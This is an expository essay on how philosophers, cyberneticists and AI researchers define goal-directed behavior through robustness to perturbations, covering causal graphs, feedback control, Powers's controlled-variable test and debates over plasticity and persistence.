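# Counterfactual robustness and causal definitions of goal-directed behavior

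## Defining preference by what happens when circumstances change

People explain one another's behavior in terms of wants, and they do the same for animals, companies, thermostats and computer programs. A person can usually say what they want, but with a wasp or a program, behavior may be the only evidence. Philosophers, engineers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore tried to define goals in terms of behavior, using *counterfactual robustness*, the property of still reaching an outcome when circumstances change. A *perturbation* is a change someone makes to a system's circumstances to see how its behavior responds. Their definitions differ on which perturbations matter and how much a system's response to them can prove.

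Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gave a short version in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from a wide range of starting points and despite a wide variety of obstacles. Soares's example, borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, is a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But suppose that it spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself into an outlet. Talk of goals would then start to be reasonable, even for an observer with no idea what was going on inside. A chess program is a less fanciful case: to win whatever the opponent plays is the same thing as to steer the board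 reliably toward checkmate. (Soares used the definition to argue that skill at long tasks tends to come with wants of this kind. One can accept the definition and reject the argument.)

This definition of preference requires neither feelings nor inner representations. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat that an AI that behaves as though it wants things may or may not have anything like human desires. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of the book on the blog Computational Complexity, singles out that "as though" as the step to examine. A simple thermostat shows that inner representations aren't needed either. It contains a strip of two metals that bends with the temperature and trips a switch, which keeps a room within a narrow range without storing a number for the temperature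 anywhere. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, lists this behavior among the simplest that Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to call "wantlike".

Soares also leaves open how wide a "wide" range has to be, and treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program keeps playing to win whatever legal move its opponent makes, but it has no response to an opponent who tips over the table. A claim that a system wants something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which changes the system can withstand.

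### Why a single success shows little

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water completely. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this rock as an example of something optimal by accident, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. An observer who saw only the original pipe could not tell the rock from a device that adjusts itself to stop leaks.

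Even when a system clearly pursues something, its behavior in one set of circumstances may fit several accounts of what it pursues. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows this with a maze. (Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out from behavior what an agent finds rewarding.) From every square in the maze, the agent takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value x alone, or it may also value a second square, y, somewhat less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit every move, and starting the agent somewhere else doesn't help because the observer has already seen what it does from every square. Moving the walls can help distinguish them. In one altered maze, the agent's route reveals that it places some value on y. In another, it gives up on x and goes to y, which shows that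 it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange the environment at will needs very few experiments to recover the agent's rewards to any chosen precision, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. By contrast, in their simulations on 10-by-10 mazes, where the highest reward was 10, the best method confined to a single maze misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. Two ambiguities remain however many experiments are run. The first is harmless, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's behavior. The second is that an agent that values all squares equally has no reason to choose one action over another, so it might, by coincidence, act in every maze as if it cared about x.

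The proof also assumes that the agent always acts optimally. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that it requires a fully visible environment and perfect generalization to new environments. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions.

### Four kinds of change

Circumstances can change in several ways, and a system can be robust to some changes but not others. One example is a person walking from home to a shop.

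The starting state can change, for example if the person sets out from the library instead of from home. They will still arrive if they know the map, but will end up in the wrong street if they have only memorized the list of turns from home.

An obstacle can appear after the system has begun to act, as when a person finds the street closed halfway along and goes around the block. A well-known animal example goes back to the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre in 1915. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. She did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. An observer who moved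 the cricket only once would have seen no difference between the two wasps.

The outcomes of the system's actions can change. For example, the shop might move from the north end of the road to the south end. Walking north is still possible, but it now leads to empty premises instead of the shop.

Finally, what the system is told can change while everything else stays the same. The shop is where it always was, but a neighbor says it has moved south. The person walks south and misses it. This failure is good evidence of the preference, because the person went where the shop would have been if the neighbor had been right. A definition that counts only successes would miss this evidence. The last two kinds of change therefore need care when combined. If the shop really moves and nobody tells the person, the walk north shows only that the person had old information.

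A thermostat that heats a room handles the first two kinds of change but fails the other two. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines its output wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat would then call for more cooling as the room got colder. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the thermostat runs the heater without stopping.

| What changes | Person walking to a shop | Thermostat heating a room |
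|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Sets out from the library and arrives | Room starts colder and still warms up |
| Obstacle on the way | Street is closed; goes around | Window is open; heater runs longer |
| What actions bring about | Shop moves; arrives, if told | Output now drives a cooler; room gets ever colder |
| What the system is told | Neighbor is wrong; walks the wrong way, then looks elsewhere | Thermometer sticks; heater never stops |

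### A three-variable example

Researchers can describe such changes exactly with a *causal graph*, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. In a small example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability *p* = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Let D be the mouse's choice, X the square where it ends up, and U a number that is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is D → X → U.

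A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. This mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy comes down to the probability that it goes right. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes more preferred, and here U does that job. The chance of cheese for each choice is then:

- right: *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
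- left: *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

An *intervention* sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside, rather than merely observing it. In Levine's illustration, seeing smoke is evidence of a fire, but switching on a smoke machine does not make a fire more likely. Similarly, suppose the mouse chooses its direction by tossing a coin. Someone who finds it on the right-hand square can infer with 75% confidence that it chose right, but someone who puts it there learns nothing about its choice, so the probability stays at 50%. Putting the mouse there is usually written do(X = right).

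Interventions on a rule are more revealing. If *q* changes from 0.9 to 0.1, the cheese is mostly on the left, and the mouse's chance of reaching it becomes 0.30 by going right and 0.70 by going left. A mouse that is pursuing the cheese and has learned of the change, say from repeated trials, will switch to the left. If *p* changes to 0.25 instead, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, and it should again switch. If both change, it should go back to the right. An uninformed mouse keeps going right in every case. Obstacles are hardly useful as a test here, because the mouse has a single move and cannot recover from a slip. The remaining tests for a system this simple are changes in what its actions bring about and in what it knows.

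Determining what an agent knows is often the hard part. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get as many good outcomes as it can. The first treatment works for 40% of its present patients and the second for 60%, and the AI knows this. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit all the existing data equally well. Under one, the first treatment will work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first will work for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has unlimited records of its choices still cannot predict which treatment it will choose, because the records do not show which model it relies on.

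As Levine notes, the same behavior is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so a surprising choice after a perturbation may come from a different goal or from a mistaken belief. It may also come from a lack of skill, which Arghal and colleagues list as a confounder for all behavioral measures of this type.

### World states, outputs and plans

Imagine a second mouse that has no interest in cheese and simply turns right. In the original setting, it behaves exactly like the first. The first mouse has a *preference over world states*, meaning over how the world turns out, while the second has at most a preference over its own outputs. An informed change to *p* or *q* distinguishes them, because only the first mouse changes its behavior to keep getting the cheese.

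Without this distinction, saying that a system has preferences tells us almost nothing, because every policy maximizes some utility function over outputs, such as the one that assigns 1 to doing what the policy prescribes and 0 to doing anything else. By that standard, even the rock in the pipe has a utility function. Some proposals for safer AI rest on the same distinction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that only computes the probabilities of answers to questions, and argues that it is not goal-directed because it does not act to push its environment toward a preferred state.

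A *plan generator* is a system that only outputs a plan, which someone or something else may carry out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this sort of AI "tool AI". His standard example, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the user instead of driving the car. The hope was to get the benefits of intelligence without an agent that acts on its own.

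Such systems are a hard case because they affect the world only through whoever uses the plan. We can apply the same changes to the walker's phone. Given a new starting point, it produces a new route. If a street closes after the phone has shown the route, the walker goes around, but the phone does nothing unless someone asks it again. Engineers would call the route by itself *open loop*, because it is fixed in advance, and the walk *closed loop*, because the walker revises the route as results come in.

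The phone only displays directions, so changing what its actions bring about means changing how the user responds to them. Suppose a user always turns the opposite way from the one on the screen, and the phone has this information. A system with a preference about where the user ends up would reverse every turn it shows, while a system with a preference only about the correctness of its routes would show the usual turns. With users who follow the directions, both systems would show the same turns, so testing more addresses would not distinguish them.

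Applying Soares's definition also requires choosing where to draw the boundary of the system. The phone and the walker together reach the shop from all over town, even when streets are closed or the walker takes a wrong turn, so the pair easily meets the definition. If the walker loses interest halfway and goes home, the pair no longer meets it, even though the phone hasn't changed.

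## Purpose as the correction of error by feedback

Psychologists used obstacles to tell purposeful behavior from mechanical behavior long before anyone drew causal graphs. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo, who wants Juliet, with iron filings near a magnet. With nothing in the way, both move in a straight line. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it forever instead of going around its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way. Romeo's end is fixed and his path can change, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped in an upturned jar of water, and a live frog, which swims back down and out under the rim.

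James made the pursuit of ends and the choice of means the criterion of mind. Experiments on frogs show how hard this criterion is to apply. When an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot has been amputated, the stump moves uselessly, and then, after a pause, many frogs wipe the knee with the left foot. The outcome is the same even though the frog's own body, rather than its surroundings, has changed. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord, arguing that, by contrast, the right trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James reported the argument without endorsing it. A skeptic could reply that acid left on the skin simply sets off a second reflex after the first.

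James thought Romeo was distinctive because the idea of an end not yet reached helps determine his action. Many scientists distrusted such explanations because they seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Feedback offered a way around this problem, since the signals that guide the behavior exist in the present.

### The 1943 classification

The classic statement of this view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the paper helped to found cybernetics, a field that studied control and communication in animals and machines together.

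The method treats the object as a closed box. An observer records its output, meaning any change that the object produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that changes the object. Behavior is any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. Since that covers nearly everything, Rosenblueth and colleagues divide it up, each time keeping only the class that interests them:

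| Question | If not | If so |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Passive: a soaring bird | Active |
| Can an observer interpret the active behavior as directed to a goal? | Random: a roulette wheel | Purposeful |
| Do signals from the goal change the purposeful behavior while it is under way? | Without feedback: a snake's strike | With feedback, or "teleological": a target-seeking torpedo |
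| Does the behavior with feedback anticipate the goal's path? | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse will be |

Predictive behavior can be first-order or second-order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it needs to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

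A goal, in this scheme, is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way, and its designer had a purpose, but its movement does not tend toward any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose or fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works. Reaching a goal is intrinsic to a target-seeking torpedo, because its own mechanism directs it to the ship.

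The torpedo uses *negative feedback*, which means that its margin of error, or how far it currently is from the goal, controls its behavior. If the torpedo points ten degrees to the left of the ship, the error turns it to the right, and the correction shrinks as the error does. Positive feedback does not correct errors but adds to whatever is already happening, as in some electrical amplifiers.

Feedback can also prevent a system from reaching its goal. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way and miss the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient can sit quietly, but when they lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more widely as it nears their mouth, and the water spills. Few people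 would conclude that the patient did not want to drink. A definition of purpose based on error correction can at least partly accommodate this case, because every swing is a response to an error.

### The snake's strike

Rosenblueth and colleagues state that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back", since some signal from the goal has to direct the behavior at some time. But they also describe purposeful behavior without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to alter the movement, so the strike is open loop once it has begun.

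The two statements are compatible if we take their words about timing literally. The snake received a signal from the frog *at some time*, when it took aim, but none *in the course of* the strike. Moving the frog before the strike would change where the snake aims, while moving it once the strike has begun would make the snake miss. But this reading considerably weakens the first statement. The snake can use a single signal received before the strike to locate the frog, but not to detect how far off the strike will be, so no margin of error controls the strike.

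The other example from Rosenblueth and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a feedback account of purpose. They imagine a machine that is insensitive to light but that someone has set to run into a luminous object. The person who aimed the machine received a signal from the goal, but the machine never does. It is hard to see how it differs from an aimed gun, which they say is not intrinsically purposeful. Either the purpose belongs to the machine together with the person who set it, or some purposeful behavior needs no feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues do not choose between these alternatives. They do restrict the word "teleological" to behavior controlled by negative feedback, and critics and followers mostly argued about that narrower definition.

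### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked almost every part of the proposal. He observed that its definition of behavior implies that a static object "behaves" if things move around it. This is true of a lamppost in traffic, but it barely weakens the proposal, because the lamppost supplies no energy and so is excluded as passive at the first step. Taylor also complained that the proposal uses "correlation" to define a goal but never defines "correlation" itself. In ordinary use, the word may mean only that two things are mutually related, which would make goals very easy to find.

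Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, without Bigelow. There seemed to be little in the earlier paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarked, to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". Their list of his targets includes the statement that a system may reach a final condition. This one matters, because a thermostat never finishes. It holds a room near a temperature for as long as it runs, so the reason for excluding the clock seems to exclude the thermostat too, although it is a standard example of negative feedback. (The causal definition of agents asks something else about a thermostat, namely whether it would follow a different rule if its output had other effects.)

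Taylor's best-known counterexample is a torpedo on a wire. *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) describes a ship pulling the torpedo toward itself by a wire attached to the torpedo's nose. The wire corrects any deviation until the torpedo hits the ship, so the torpedo should count as teleological too. According to Malapi-Nelson, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor was relying on an outdated, Newtonian picture of causes, and they called some of the objections merely verbal and others not worth addressing.

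They had a better answer in their own table, where the torpedo's motion counts as passive because the ship supplies the energy. But this answer fails if the torpedo carries its own motor and winch and reels itself in along the wire. It then supplies the energy and closes in on the ship however the ship turns. The 1943 method does not allow an engineer to open the casing and see that the winch turns at the same speed whatever the error, whereas the rudder of a target-seeking torpedo responds to the error.

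Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, pointed out that Taylor and other critics had mainly attacked this black-box approach and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the notion of feedback more or less intuitively. The winch example shows why that was a mistake, since the pull of the wire might count as a signal from the goal unless we specify what such a signal is.

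In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also criticized Taylor for not giving his own account of purpose. Taylor conceded in his rejoinder that this omission made his criticism less interesting, but denied that it made it weaker. He then gave an account in terms of desire and belief. The beliefs need not be conscious. A person whose chair collapses believed that it would hold, even if they had never thought about it. This account easily excludes torpedoes, unless one attributes beliefs to them. It is less helpful for a wasp, because an observer would have to infer the wasp's desires and beliefs from the behavior they are supposed to explain.

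In his rejoinder, Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He cited an earlier argument that one can plausibly select any state that actually results as the "goal". A torpedo that sinks a ship also destroys itself and ends up on the seabed, which leaves the question of why sinking the ship is its goal and the other results are not.

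### Whether the goal depends on the observer

The phrase "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal" raises that question, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call their definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They keep the concept because of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that result, and the muscles follow without separate commands. When an experimenter stimulates the motor areas of the brain, the movement occurs without a purpose. They conclude that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. That may well be right about people, but it relies on what happens inside them, which the method was meant to leave out, and it doesn't apply to torpedoes.

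Purpose defined by feedback still depends on an observer. Rosenblueth and colleagues define the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so an observer has to choose a goal before there is any error to measure.

As with the agent in the maze, experiments can narrow the choice of goal. Suppose a torpedo steers by the noise of a ship's engines. If it hits the ship, its goal could have been either the ship or the loudest noise around. If the ship tows a louder noisemaker some distance behind it and the torpedo turns toward the noisemaker, the first interpretation is wrong. The same experiment counts against the seabed as the goal if a torpedo that misses keeps turning back toward the noise instead of diving. Observers still have to think of the candidate goals, and some ambiguity may remain, but the result depends on what the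 torpedo does rather than on what the observer prefers to believe.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers made this kind of experiment into a general procedure. The procedure rests on a model from *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960). A sensor turns some variable in the environment into a feedback signal *f*. A comparator subtracts *f* from a reference signal *r*, which represents the value the system is to maintain. The difference, or error, *e* = *r* − *f*, drives the output, which acts on the environment and so changes what the sensor picks up. The feedback is negative if, for any error, the loop tends to bring *f* closer to *r*.

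In this model the goal is a signal inside the system, so it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. It also concerns what the system senses, which is why the thermostat with the stuck thermometer kept heating. Such a system has a preference over world states only to the extent that its sensor tracks the world.

A simplified case shows how the loop resists disturbance. Let *i* be the sensed variable, *o* the system's effect on it and *d* the disturbance, so that *i* = *o* + *d*. Suppose the reference value is 0 and the system pushes back in proportion to the error, so that *o* = −*Gi*, where *G* is the strength of the loop. Substituting gives *i* = *d*/(1 + *G*). Powers later estimated *G* at 30 or more in people doing a simple tracking task. When *G* is 30, a disturbance that would have moved the variable by 31 millimeters moves it by 1 millimeter.

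The reference signal is hidden, but its effects are not, and an experimenter can look for them in five steps:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Disturb that variable.
3. Work out from the physical situation how much it should vary if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance.
4. Compare this with how much it actually varies. If it varies far less, something is opposing the disturbance.
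5. Check that the system senses the variable, for example by blocking its view.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, ran the test on people at a computer screen. In the basic version, the person uses a stick to move a short bar of light, the cursor, up and down. The cursor's position is the sum of the stick's effect and a slowly changing random number that the person cannot see. In the relevant experiment, one stick moves four cursors side by side, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moves the first and third cursors in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. The person picks any cursor and holds it as steady as possible while the other three wander, and the observer has to find out which one the person picked.

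For each cursor, Powers calculated a stability factor, which Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, a collection that reprints the paper, gives as

*S* = 1 − √(*V*<sub>exp</sub> / *V*<sub>obs</sub>).

*V*<sub>obs</sub> is the variance of the cursor's position, which measures how widely it moves around its average. *V*<sub>exp</sub> is the variance we would expect if the stick and the disturbance moved independently, the sum of their separate contributions. If the two variances are equal, *S* is 0 and there is no sign of control. A negative *S* means that the person's actions stabilize the cursor, and a positive *S* means that they make it less stable.

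For a cursor that the person was controlling, *S* was typically between −4 and −9, meaning that its movements were between a fifth and a tenth of the size expected without control. For the other cursors, *S* fell as low as −1 in short runs but was close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. When Powers covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person no longer controlled it, but covering the others made no difference.

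For example, if the stick and the disturbance each contribute a variance of 100, *V*<sub>exp</sub> is 200. If the person's movements have a correlation of −0.99 with the disturbance, the two nearly cancel and the cursor's variance is 200 − 198 = 2, so *S* = 1 − √100 = −9. With a correlation of −0.96, the variance is 8 and *S* is −4.

These correlations are odd if behavior is a response to a stimulus. In Powers's experiments, the stick's position usually had a correlation stronger than 0.99 with the disturbance, which the person could not see, and weaker than 0.1 with the controlled cursor, which was the person's only source of information about the disturbance. A researcher who looked for the stimulus by searching for strong correlations would reject the cursor, the one variable the person was trying to control.

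### What the response to a disturbance reveals

Powers also changed the connection between the stick and the cursor so that the same hand movement had a larger effect near the edges of the screen than in the middle. Most people noticed nothing and kept the cursor as steady as before. But their hand movements followed a different curve, which Powers could calculate from the new connection without knowing anything about the person. In a more difficult version, the stick worked backward near the middle of the screen. A few people complained that it was broken, but they learned to skip quickly across that region and carried on as well as anyone else. An observer may therefore learn about the environment from the form of a system's response, and about the system's goal from what it keeps constant.

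The same reasoning predicts how fast an animal will press a lever for food. Suppose that an animal gets one pellet for every *n* presses and acts to keep its food coming at a fixed rate, say 2 pellets a minute. It should press 20 times a minute at *n* = 10 and 40 times a minute at *n* = 20. If the experimenter adds 1 free pellet a minute, the animal should press only 10 times a minute at *n* = 10, and with 2 free pellets a minute it should stop pressing. Powers found these predictions consistent with earlier observations that animals press faster when each pellet requires more presses and that free food reduces pressing.

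The person, not the experimenter, also decides what value to maintain. A later demonstration of the tracking task (Marken 2014, in *Nature of Control*) invites users to hold the cursor about an inch to the right of its target. Their control looks poor when measured by the cursor's distance from the target, but it remains good on a stability measure, which here compares the cursor's actual variation with what it would have been if the user had done nothing. The test can therefore detect a goal that the experimenter did not assign.

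It cannot supply the guess in step 1. In another experiment with the four cursors, Powers asked people to keep some aspect of the display constant other than the position of a single cursor. They could hold the first cursor level with the fourth while both drifted up and down, for example, or keep three cursors in a straight line. Powers counted at least 16 variables that a person could control with the one stick, though only one at a time. An observer who tested each cursor separately could miss all the other variables. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) found that people are poor at making such guesses by eye. Across three studies, most participants failed to identify the intention of someone who was controlling the position of a knot between two rubber bands.

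Step 3 depends on the observer's knowledge of physics. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after every nudge. An observer who forgot about the slope would expect the marble to wander much farther than it does, and would conclude that the marble controls its position. Including the slope would predict the motion exactly, and *S* would be 0. The test identifies opposition that the known physical forces do not explain, so an observer who is wrong about those forces can mistakenly attribute a purpose to the object.

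The snake is also still a problem, because a test that moves the frog in mid-strike would detect no control, even in a snake that catches most of the frogs it aims at. A test that moves the frog between strikes would detect control, because the snake would aim again each time. James saw this variation in means toward a constant end in Romeo, and philosophers who called it persistence and plasticity could recognize it without first finding a feedback signal.

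## Purpose as reaching the same end from different starts and by different means

A snake can hit frogs in many different places, but it cannot correct a strike once it has begun. Philosophers in the middle of the 20th century called these two abilities *plasticity* and *persistence*. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. The system is persistent if it makes up for disturbances on the way, where a disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome had the system not adjusted. The snake's strike is plastic but not persistent, while the flight of a falcon chasing a pigeon is both.

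The two properties correspond to the first two kinds of change in the walker example, a new starting state and an obstacle on the way. The biologist E. S. Russell summed up both in the rule that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it", which appears in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*. Russell added that an animal that normally combines several methods may make up for the failure of one by using the others more.

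### Three definitions and one steam engine

Three philosophical versions of this idea are easiest to compare on a single machine. The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. When it speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. Suppose that the engine drives a mill and that its speed settles at 100 × *V*/*L* revolutions per minute, where *V* is the opening of the valve, at most 8, and *L* is the load. The goal is a speed of 100. (A real governor holds the speed only roughly constant.)

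In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Richard Braithwaite considered what would follow from an event in a system under different *field conditions*, or surrounding circumstances. Each set of conditions determines a chain of causes and effects. The sets for which the chain ends in the goal make up the *variancy*, and the behavior is plastic if the variancy has more than one member. When someone starts the engine, it ends up at a speed of 100 under any load up to 8, so the variancy contains all those loads. If the valve rusts in place at 4, only a load of exactly 4 gives a speed of 100, so the behavior is no longer plastic.

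Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) has a more demanding condition, *directive correlation*. It concerns a response *R* and a circumstance *E*, both at time *t*₁, and an outcome *G* at a later time *t*₂. *R* is directively correlated with *E* with respect to *G* if there is some variable at an earlier time *t*₀ such that:

- changing this variable within some range would change both *R* and *E*
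- all the resulting pairs of *R* and *E*, and no other pairs, would bring about *G*.

In the mill, the earlier variable is how fast the miller feeds in grain. More grain makes the stones harder to turn, which briefly slows the engine and so opens the valve. A load of 3 with a valve opening of 3 leads to a speed of 100, as does a load of 6 with an opening of 6, but a load of 3 with an opening of 6 leads to a speed of 200. The definition is counterfactual, as Tugby notes, because it concerns what the load and the valve opening would have been if the miller had fed in grain at a different rate.

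Directive correlation doesn't require feedback, so it also covers the snake. The frog's position when the snake takes aim affects both where the snake strikes and where the frog is a moment later, and the snake catches the frog only if the two match.

Ernest Nagel's definition, which Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) sets out in detail, concerns the parts of the system. The system's goal state depends on a set of variables. A *primary variation* is a change in one of them that would take the system out of the goal state if the others stayed as they were. The system is *directively organized* toward the goal if, for some range of primary variations, the other variables change so as to keep it in the goal state or bring it back. With the load and the valve both at 4, raising the load to 5 would slow the engine to 80, but the governor opens the valve to 5 and the speed returns to 100. A load of 10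 is outside the range, because even a fully open valve gives only 80. Nagel counts a system with a wider range as more directively organized.

To avoid counting marbles as goal-directed, Nagel also required the variables to be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. For example, if someone unhitches the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement "somewhat obscure".

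### The marble in the bowl

The marble that returns to the bottom of its bowl is both plastic and persistent, and so is a pendulum that swings back to rest after a gust of wind. Nagel conceded that without a further condition, almost every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, which would make the term useless. The independence requirement seems to help exclude such cases, because the laws of motion make the force that returns the marble depend on how far it is pushed.

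Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tested this requirement on a series of pendulums. A pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature has two independent variables, temperature and gravity, but no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't exclude all pendulums either, because a steel bob above a magnet has them. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also a standard biological example. A mammal's kidneys remove water from its blood and its muscles release water into it, which keeps the blood at about 90% water, but each responds to the blood rather than to the other. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbances would exclude every well-functioning system, because such a system works by matching its restoring forces to the disturbances.

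Nagel's last version allowed for this by requiring disturbance and response to be independent apart from any connection that the system itself creates. An engine meets this requirement because disconnecting its governor leaves the two independent. Bedau replied that the marble meets it too, because a pushed marble no longer returns once the bowl is smashed. This seems right if the system includes both the marble and the bowl. In both cases, general laws and a particular arrangement of parts together produce the correction, and it is hard to see why the linkage should count as such an arrangement if the bowl's curved surface does not.

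One could instead require negative feedback, which excludes the marble. But it excludes the snake's strike as well.

Bedau concluded that no condition on a system's mechanics will work, and that goal-directedness requires value, which the marble lacks because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the same motion would belong to a goal-directed system. This account fits organs and tools well, but it fits a thermostat in an abandoned house less well, because the thermostat benefits nobody yet behaves just as it did when people lived there.

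The remaining option is to accept that the marble is goal-directed. In *Teleology*, Tugby asks why we shouldn't call it goal-directed to a lower degree than a homing missile, and points out that Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to include a magnetic compass. Bedau objects that a broken system would then have the wrong goal. A thermostat with a stuck thermometer, for example, would have the goal of reaching whatever temperature the room settles at. That is a real problem, although it may not bother someone who wants to know what a machine will do rather than what its designer intended. Okasha adds a reason not to rely too heavily on intuitions about marbles. Nagel and others in the debate assumed that they already knew which systems were goal-directed, but "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology and may not name a natural kind.

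### Goals that are missing, missed or ambiguous

A homing missile that chases a decoy until it runs out of fuel never reaches the aircraft. People have also searched for things that do not exist, such as the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail. From 1959 on, Israel Scheffler used such searches to argue against theories of purpose, because a thing that does not exist cannot send signals or be at the end of several routes.

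Dropping the requirement that the system reach its goal makes it unclear what the goal is. Scheffler's example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat gets no mouse, but it also gets no bird and no cream. Tugby's example is a baby who cries at night while the parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. If a goal is just a pattern of behavior, there may be no fact for the parents to know about which of these the baby wanted.

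The natural reply is that the cat *would* have caught a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby collects counterexamples to this reply:

- The cat's owner would have offered it salmon at the very moment the mouse appeared, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse.
- Someone wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing how intimidating the lock is.
- A bird of prey is trying to kill but only ever wounds, so its behavior suggests the wrong goal.
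- The cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, though it wasn't waiting for cream.

Adding "if nothing interferes" doesn't solve the problem. A complete list of possible interferences would be endless, and if interference means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes trivial. Tugby notes that philosophers met the same difficulties when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility by what an object would do. He suspects that both kinds of definition are misguided, and suggests that being goal-directed may be a real property of a system, one that explains what the system would do instead of consisting in it.

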